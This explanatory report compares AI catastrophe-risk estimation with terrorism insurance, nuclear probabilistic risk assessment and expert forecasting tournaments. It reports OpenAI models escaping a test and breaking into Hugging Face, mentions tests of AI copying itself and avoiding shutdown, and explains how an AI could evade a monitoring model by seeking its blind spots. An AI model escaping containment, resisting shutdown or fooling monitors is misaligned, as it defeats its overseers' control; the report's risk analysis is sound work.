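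Since 2016 the Treasury has also used the programme to collect estimates, by giving insurers a hypothetical attack and asking what they would owe (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, 2026). In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. For one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses were over $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

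Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI and argue that insurers' discipline would reduce attention to the least plausible catastrophes. That seems optimistic, because the exercise they describe would estimate a scenario's cost but not its probability, so even an implausible scenario could get a very precise cost estimate. The exercise would still be useful because it would show which losses insurers couldn't pay, and because people who disagree about the probability of an AI disaster can still work together on estimating its cost.

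### Insurers exclude AI

American insurers have started to treat AI much as they treated terrorism in early 2002. Many company policies don't mention AI, so they may cover the harm it causes, which the industry calls silent cover. Verisk's subsidiary ISO, which writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and personal injuries such as defamation. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any trained system that can create "content or responses".

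The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company with such a policy might lose its cover because a plaintiff claimed that AI was involved, even if it wasn't.

Over 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the think tank CSIS. State regulators have raised few objections. CSIS cites a news report that they approved more than 80% of requests. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41% but a rejection rate below 1%. Filings still awaiting a decision may explain much of the difference.

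Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI may not do so. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects most kinds of policy to exclude AI in some form before long. But she thinks some insurers will cover it for an extra charge instead, because customers may not want a policy that leaves out a tool they use every day. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI.

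A few companies do sell AI cover. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if an AI system's error rate is worse than an agreed level. Munich Re can measure that rate beforehand and base its price on it. Two specialist firms also offer cover, Armilla up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million.

These sums are small next to what the largest developers might owe. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

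The Geneva Association, the insurers' own research body, found that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. It fails one because the largest possible loss is too big, and another because customers know much more than insurers do about how they use AI. CSIS is inconsistent about the third. The size of a typical loss is also hard to judge. A chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while criminals used a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation of real people) to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.

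AI agents have made the silent policies harder to interpret. Many policies cover what a "user" does, and if that word means an employee or contractor, they may not cover an agent acting on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Shortly before OpenAI acknowledged the break-in, Verisk confirmed it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. A report that AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to such agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced.

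### Proposals for government cover

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses that are too large for private insurers, but not put it into effect yet. It also recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed inspectors who could check how companies use AI. The database should come first, because insurers need records of past losses to set prices.

Yoshua Bengio would require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as operators of nuclear plants must. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined private insurance with government cover for nuclear accidents. An insurer that had to pay for an AI developer's mistakes would have good reason to inspect the developer's safety measures and to charge careless developers more.

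CSIS raises a practical objection to copying the nuclear law for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and an accident is fairly easy to identify. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator. Officials would first have to decide which of those losses counted as one event.

Cyber insurance is also a reason not to expect too much of insurers as safety inspectors. The market took about 20 years to mature. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research CSIS discusses, conclude that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. By reimbursing ransom payments, insurers may even have helped finance more attacks.

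A government can also push insurers to cover AI before the insurers have good data. In March 2026 Chinese ministries issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance and called for reserve funds to support it. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers some claims over copyright, likeness and reputation. China's government wants companies to adopt AI quickly and influences what insurers offer, but its insurers don't obviously know more about AI risk than American ones.

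### What a refusal to insure means

The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, found that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". This contradicts a reader's claim, in a comment under the essay by Carpenter and colleagues, that insurers "have already done the math" and refused to take on AI risk.

Insurers don't normally refuse cover just because a loss is likely. They sell policies to young drivers, who crash often, and charge them more. If insurers had good evidence that AI systems caused expensive accidents every year, many would offer cover at a high price.

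A better reason for an insurer to exclude AI losses is that it can't tell which customers are careful. Suppose half of its customers use AI carefully and have a 0.5% chance each year of a $10 million loss, while the other half are careless and have a 5% chance. The expected annual losses are $50,000 for a careful customer and $500,000 for a careless one. If the insurer charged everyone the average, $275,000, careful customers would find that far too expensive and leave, and it would lose an average of $225,000 a year on each careless customer who stayed. It might sensibly refuse to sell the policy at all, even though half of its customers were low-risk.

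Correlated losses can make a risk uninsurable even when everyone knows the probability. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies. Each pays $1 million if the customer's AI system fails badly, and each customer has a 1% chance of such a failure in a year. The table compares systems that fail independently with systems that all use the same model and fail together.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
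|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim on each policy | 1% | 1% |
| Average yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loss in a typical year | about $100 million | nothing |
| Loss in a 1-in-100 year | about $124 million | $10 billion |

An insurer with $150 million could run the first business comfortably, but the second would bankrupt it in the bad year, even though the probability and the average loss are the same. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry's main fear is this kind of loss, where one AI provider's mistake "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

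Insurers have acted more as if they can't estimate AI losses and worry that many could happen together than as if they think AI is especially dangerous. They offer cover where they can measure an error rate, and keep the limits low so that no single failure can ruin them. Several people who study the market want better data on ordinary losses and a government backstop for losses that hit many policyholders at once.

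Willingness to insure is also weak evidence that a risk is low. Before Hurricane Andrew, insurers covered houses in Florida because they didn't know how much they could lose, and before 2001 they included terrorism at no extra charge. Anyone who took those policies as proof of low risk would have been badly wrong. Insurers may be making the same kind of mistake with much of today's silent AI cover, where policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses.

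Even a well-informed insurance market would reveal little about the probability of human extinction. An insurer that sells a policy with a $50 million limit owes at most $50 million, whether an accident destroys one building or kills a tenth of humanity. Its premium must reflect the chance of an accident that costs at least that much, but the insurer has no financial reason to estimate how much worse the accident could be.

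## Nuclear safety: a disowned estimate and its return

In August 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran and regulated the country's nuclear programme, told the US Congress that it had begun a study to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster. The study was meant partly to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on insurance cover for nuclear accidents. No reactor accident had killed a member of the American public, so the AEC had to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had not happened, as people who worry about AI do now.

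*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident in a nuclear reactor, which has thousands of safety components.

### Safety rules without odds

Early regulators knew too little about accidents to calculate how likely they were, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work in 1975. The regulators instead chose a set of accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required every plant to withstand them. They also required several layers of protection, so that safety never depended on one part. Engineers call this the deterministic approach.

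The approach still relied on judgements of probability, but nobody wrote them down as numbers. For example, regulators considered a rupture of the reactor vessel so improbable that they did not require plants to withstand one. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested stating such judgements openly, by setting an acceptable frequency for accidents according to how much radioactive iodine they released.

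### From a failed generator to a melted core

Rasmussen's team used a method now called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of parts and human actions. The analyst starts with something going wrong and asks, at each later step, whether the next safeguard works. Each possible answer adds a branch to a diagram called an event tree.

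Here is a small example with invented numbers. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the pumps need electricity. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every ten years. It has two emergency generators, either of which can run the pumps, and each fails 2% of the time. If both fail, the crew has a 75% chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats.

| First generator | Second generator | Crew restores power | Result | Times per year |
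|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | not needed | safe | 0.098 |
| fails | works | not needed | safe | 0.00196 |
| fails | fails | yes | safe | 0.00003 |
| fails | fails | no | core damage | 0.00001 |

The frequency in the last row is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years. The analyst does the same for every other starting event and adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage. This doesn't require any observed meltdowns, because generators and valves fail often enough for analysts to measure their failure rates.

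The multiplication is valid only if one generator's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Suppose both are in the same basement, and a tenth of each one's failures come from floods that disable both. Each generator still fails 2% of the time, but both fail together about 0.23% of the time instead of 0.04%. Core damage becomes nearly six times as frequent, about once in 17,000 years. A third generator would have cut the original risk by 98%, but if it is in the same basement, it cuts the new risk by only 14%.

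Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several backup systems at once. In 2011 a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

### The 1975 study and its summary

In October 1975, the NRC published Rasmussen's final report, usually called WASH-1400 after its document number. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and estimated that most melts would kill few people or none.

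The public mostly heard comparisons. According to the NRC's press release, quoted in papers that agency lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) later sent to licensing officials, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. Someone living near a plant had one chance in five billion a year of dying in a reactor accident, according to the release. The NRC's chairman called the report "a soundly based and impressive work".

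The car and plane crash figures in these comparisons came from records of deaths, but the reactor figure came from a long chain of estimates. Readers of the press release had no way to see how uncertain that figure was.

### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear matters, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group under Harold Lewis, a University of California professor (not the lawyer who circulated the papers). The members came from universities, national laboratories, another federal agency and the power industry's research institute.

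The group reported in September 1978. It could not tell whether WASH-1400's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the margins of error were, in general, "greatly understated". It blamed too little data for many of the estimates, the lack of a way to quantify common-cause failures, and some questionable statistics. The group had found false precision, so critics of nuclear power could not cite its report as proof that reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen had calculated.

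The reviewers were harsher on the study's staff for sometimes ignoring or evading good criticisms of the draft, and for writing so unclearly that outsiders had trouble following the reasoning. Harold Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary did not summarise the report. He considered it a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks.

Yet the same group considered event trees and related diagrams the best tool available when there was adequate data. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group had recommended "much wider use of the methodology" to direct research and regulation towards a plant's real weaknesses.

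In January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis report's findings. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary of WASH-1400 and said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA in regulation. In reply to a letter dated 23 January, the agency explained that it had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400.

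The agency had meanwhile asked its staff how they had used the study. They found that it was mentioned often but had played a substantive part in only a few licensing cases, and only three needed reconsideration. They also admitted that most of their letters on the subject had not properly stated the uncertainties, and that officials might have improperly used the results to calm concerns. Before 1979, then, the agency had probably used the estimate more to reassure people than to regulate reactors.

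### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The crew misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and roughly half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation got out.

One accident could not show whether Rasmussen's total was right. American power reactors had run for a combined 400 to 500 years, so at a rate of one core melt per 20,000 years of operation, the chance of a melt by then was a little over 2%. Either the country had been unlucky or the estimate was too low. But WASH-1400 had identified this kind of accident as important. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been the regulators' main concern.

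The accident therefore improved the standing of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) much more than that of the overall risk estimate. Before the accident, regulators had used probabilities only for special questions, such as whether an aircraft or a tornado might hit a site, according to the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995). Both major investigations of the accident recommended using PRA more widely alongside the traditional analysis.

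### How safe is safe enough

In May 1979 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts established by Congress, recommended numerical safety goals. The committee accepted that engineering judgement would often have to settle a question, but thought numbers could serve as yardsticks for that judgement.

The committee published a trial version in 1980, with an upper limit and a lower goal for each kind of risk. Risks above the limit were unacceptable. The goal for large-scale fuel melting was less than once in 10,000 years per reactor. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with great confidence, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events could cause multiple failures. It gave extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths. It also proposed spending up to $1 million on safety improvements for each later cancer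 death prevented, and up to $5 million for each early death prevented.

After a trial period, the NRC adopted its final goals in 1986. A document from the NRC gives the two numerical objectives:

- Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that an average person near a plant runs from all other accidents.
- A plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes for people in the area.

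If other accidents kill five people in 10,000 each year, the first objective allows a reactor risk of 0.1% of that, or one in two million. No calculation can establish that 0.1% is the right share, and many people in the industry had argued for 1%.

The goals compare reactors with everyday dangers, as the 1975 press release did to describe how safe reactors were, but they use the comparison to define how much risk the regulator is prepared to accept. An official can defend that choice without claiming to know the exact risk of any plant. The goals were also "not a regulation", according to the same document, so a plant could not break the law by missing them.

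### What the numbers may decide

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1995 policy statement called for more use of probabilistic risk assessment, as far as methods and data allowed, to complement the deterministic rules. The statement and the responses to comments published with it gave numerical risk estimates a different role in each kind of decision.

| Decision | Role of the numbers |
|---|---|
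| Whether all plants need a new safety requirement | Officials compare the risk with the safety goals, allowing for uncertainty |
| Whether to license a particular plant | Officials may not apply the safety goals; a PRA can be part of the justification |
| Whether one plant must make an improvement | The plant's own PRA counts, together with deterministic analysis |
| Whether an existing rule is too strict | A PRA can support changing it, but plants must obey it until then |
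| How serious a violation is | A PRA may inform the judgement but does not define the category |

None of these relies on a probability alone to settle the matter. The NRC also wanted the supporting data to be public so that outsiders could check it. It admitted that analysts still had no fully developed way to model the influence of management or errors of commission, in which someone takes a harmful action rather than failing to take a necessary one. The crew at Three Mile Island had made such an error. The agency answered complaints about uncertainty by saying that the deterministic rules were subject to the same gaps in knowledge, which PRA often exposed.

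Both sides of the regulatory debate distrusted PRA. One commenter thought the draft policy favoured deregulation, while another feared it would add another layer of rules. Ten years earlier, the NRC's policy on severe accidents had recorded environmental groups' complaints about over-reliance on PRA. The advisory committee's concerns about inconsistent use of PRA by the agency's own staff also led to a review by the NRC (1994).

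The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, showed how much the results could vary by comparing the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which share a design and an owner. The first calculations put the probability of an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times that at Sequoyah, and later ones put it at twice that at Sequoyah. The group took this as a reason to distrust the numbers, and a regulator who had relied on the first set would have been badly misled. But analysts could at least recheck and revise the calculations. Evan Hubinger and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel have no list of components to recheck when they disagree about AI.

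### The rules in 2026

PRA has a larger role in the NRC's newest licensing rules, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Reactor developers can choose these rules or the older ones. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that PRA largely complements other analysis under the older rules, but under Part 53 it is central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies and security.

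The rule itself, eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* (2026), is less absolute. A plant must have a probabilistic risk assessment, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination, and must update the analysis at least every five years. For accidents that the plant's safety systems must be able to stop, the company must still use deterministic methods and conservative assumptions.

The general safety criteria contain no maximum probability. eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) requires the analysis to include measures of overall risk that meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC. Applicants propose both the measures and the objectives. California's AI law also leaves developers to set their own thresholds, but a reactor company cannot operate until the regulator accepts its choice.

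This makes the reviewers more important, and the government is reducing the work of one group of them, the NRC's advisory committee. A May 2025 executive order told the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum. On 12 November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee on new kinds of reactor and other safety-significant issues. The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule.

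Outside review should still cover unfamiliar designs, which need it most. But the committee's complaint was about inconsistent use of PRA in the staff's everyday work, and it is unclear whether the new limits would allow a similar complaint. Weak outside review was one of the Lewis group's main criticisms in 1978.

The NRC may change its rules further. Patel (2026) describes a 553-page proposal in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, and Hale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the agency wants to base more of its rules on risk, for existing plants as well as new ones.

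### Reactors and AI systems

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe far exceed the risk allowed under the 1986 goals. If the annual risk were constant, Hubinger's 10% over a decade would give each person about a 1% chance of dying each year, which is 20,000 times the NRC's first objective of one in two million. The expert panel's 2% by 2050, for a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, would still imply an annual risk more than 150 times that limit.

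Numerical estimates of AI risk are harder to trust than those for reactors. Most of the numbers in a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment come from records of equipment that operators have run and repaired for decades, and a reactor's design changes slowly enough for a five-year update to make sense. Nobody has such records for the steps by which an AI system might escape human control. Testers can count how often a model breaks a rule in a thousand trials, but the company may replace that model within months, and its successor may behave differently.

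Engineers can also compare reactor estimates with experience, whereas there is no such record for AI catastrophe. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total, and five have had severe meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation, worse than the advisory committee's 1980 goal of one per 10,000. The comparison is rough, because the designs differ and the three Fukushima meltdowns had a single cause.

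An AI system might also act strategically, which undermines the calculation more than missing data does. Suppose a company uses a second model to check the first, and in tests the checker catches 99% of harmful actions. An analyst drawing an event tree would put the checker's failure rate at 1%, which is reasonable if harmful actions occur at random. But a system trying to avoid detection would look for actions the checker misses, so the true failure rate could be close to 100%. If the company built the checker and the system it checks from the same model, they may also share blind spots, much as the two generators shared a basement.

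Nuclear analysts have never fully solved their own version of this problem, which is sabotage. A harmful AI system would be much more like a saboteur, or an operator who takes a wrong action, than like a stuck valve.

One argument for adapting the method to AI anyway is that it is already used outside reactors. The NRC applies a version of PRA to underground stores for nuclear waste, which have to work for thousands of years and have no track record of comparable length. In 1995 the agency rejected a commenter's objection that only deterministic techniques were suitable for waste. The EU's code of practice for AI asks companies to estimate the probability of each risk, which suggests that its drafters expect something similar to be possible for AI. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for a loss of control already have the form of a short event tree, and some researchers are building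 quantitative AI risk models.

This case is strongest for narrow scenarios with familiar steps, such as a criminal using a model to help break into a power company. Security specialists know something about each step and can estimate how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk. The case is much weaker for loss of control, because an event tree contains only the paths that somebody has thought of. Rasmussen's team could draw on well-understood physics to list those paths, and the Lewis group still thought the team's margins of error were far too narrow. An AI regulator could use such a tree to find the weakest safeguard, as Harold Lewis recommended, and still refuse to publish the total probability.

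## The 2022 extinction-risk tournament and the dispute over its use in policy

Without a complete event tree for AI, anyone who wants a total probability of catastrophe has to ask people for their judgement. The most elaborate attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Philip Tetlock and the other organisers ran it to find out how likely skilled forecasters think human extinction is, and whether people who disagree about it can change each other's minds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the tournament was well run, but they use its results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) to argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers.

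### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects related to existential risk, such as AI and pandemics.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, moved to teams that mixed the two, and finally looked at another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts throughout. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

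The outcomes of questions about 2100 won't be known in time to award prizes, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. If everyone thinks carefully about a question, the best way to predict their answers should be to think carefully about it too. When researchers tried the method on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. But it works only if forecasters have no easier way to predict the others' answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone who enters a second tournament can start from the published medians of the first.

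The table shows forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of each group answered below the lower quartile, and a quarter above the upper one.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The superforecasters took AI seriously compared with other dangers. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 4% for a nuclear one, but thought AI was about ten times more likely than nuclear weapons to kill everyone. Their forecast for extinction by AI more than quadrupled when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, so their low figure partly reflects doubts about timing.

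Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Officials who wanted a single estimate from the tournament therefore got two, which differed by a factor of eight.

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median 2% chance of extinction by AI. In a follow-up, they showed people the odds of some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the change mainly to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to whatever numbers they have in mind.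 Most percentages in everyday life are between 1 and 100, whereas "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind. At least one of the public's two answers must be very far off, though the experts' answers might have changed less.

### The concerned and the sceptical

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again, with fewer people and only on the risk from AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

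| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

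("Severe harm" includes large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.)

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Both groups expected much the same technology, but they disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

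The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions, usually answerable by 2030, whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said they would respond to such demonstrations but not to theoretical arguments. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test in July 2026 is at least close to what they had in mind. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that one of the best cruxes would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

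Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Each group had in effect chosen its own reference class, and neither found a reason to switch during eight weeks of discussion.

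Readers of the summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One commenter thought that predicting a break with the past requires a longer argument, so the concerned group's many-step reasoning might simply come with its position. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to convince people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is too. The reply seems a fair objection to the 20% figure, but it is weaker against the tournament's 3%, because the Institute had deliberately chosen people who disagreed strongly and had found the concerned group through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism movement.

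### What had happened by 2025

By 2025 the Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI progress that took place.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
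| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is limited evidence for trusting the experts' 3% estimate for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38%. The four results have largely one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they count for less than four independent tests. Predicting AI's capabilities more accurately also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of its dangers.

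Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, expecting, for example, cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be. Individual forecasters were much more accurate than members of the public, but no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

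The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This is the most important result for policy because it means an official can't use the accuracy scores to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent writer on AI risk, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

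### Asking again every few months

A single tournament goes out of date quickly, so the Institute now puts new questions to its expert panel in waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In November an AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

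According to Alexander, the best forecasters underestimate AI progress every year, even though their methods work well in other fields. Such a pattern would be stronger evidence of a problem with their AI forecasts than a single surprise.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel's members have changed their minds. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% in the first wave to 53% in the eighth. Among superforecasters, the most common answer moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

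AI models can update their forecasts far more often than people can, but their forecasts also differ. On the dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, the four models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

Policymakers also need to know what a policy would change, which is a harder question. Suppose a government is more likely to license AI developers after a frightening accident. Forecasters might then correctly expect more danger in futures with licensing than in those without it, even if licensing reduces the danger. Alexander reports that when the Institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on "if X, then how likely is Y?" than on ordinary questions. Its researchers are now trying causal forecasts on the strategy game Freeciv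 because they can replay a game from the same point with one thing changed, which is impossible with a real law.

### No reference class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using AI risk forecasts, but not to the forecasts as research or as a help to companies making private decisions. They argue that a policymaker who acts on a forecast, unlike someone who picks a winner in the Kentucky Derby, must be able to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. They see only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: past cases, a reliable model of how the event comes about, or the forecaster's own judgement.

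To estimate a probability from past cases, a forecaster needs a reference class, meaning a set of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no class is perfect and that some fit better than others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for setting a premium. Tetlock has argued that even Greece leaving the euro, which no country had done, could be classed as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

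Even a large dataset may not help to estimate the risk of extinction if it covers only much smaller events. titotal takes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern, and extends that pattern to an attack that kills everyone. The result is a 3-in-a-billion chance over 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take seriously. The pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extends it by another factor of ten million. A slight change in the pattern beyond the observed range would make the answer a thousand times smaller.

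A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. Researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but nobody could use those estimates to work out whether people could control it.

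Breaking a problem into steps can make an estimate look as if it rests on a theory when it doesn't. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each (0.5⁶ is about 1.6%). As titotal explains, the likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives the early ones is probably strong enough to survive the later ones too.

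Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining kind of estimate, subjective probability, "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite explanations that tournament participants wrote. One participant suggested that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident. Others thought AI might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such speculation is harmless but gives no reason to prefer a forecaster's hunch to anyone else's. Harford made the same complaint in October 2026, asking "why not just make up a number and call it P(doom)?"

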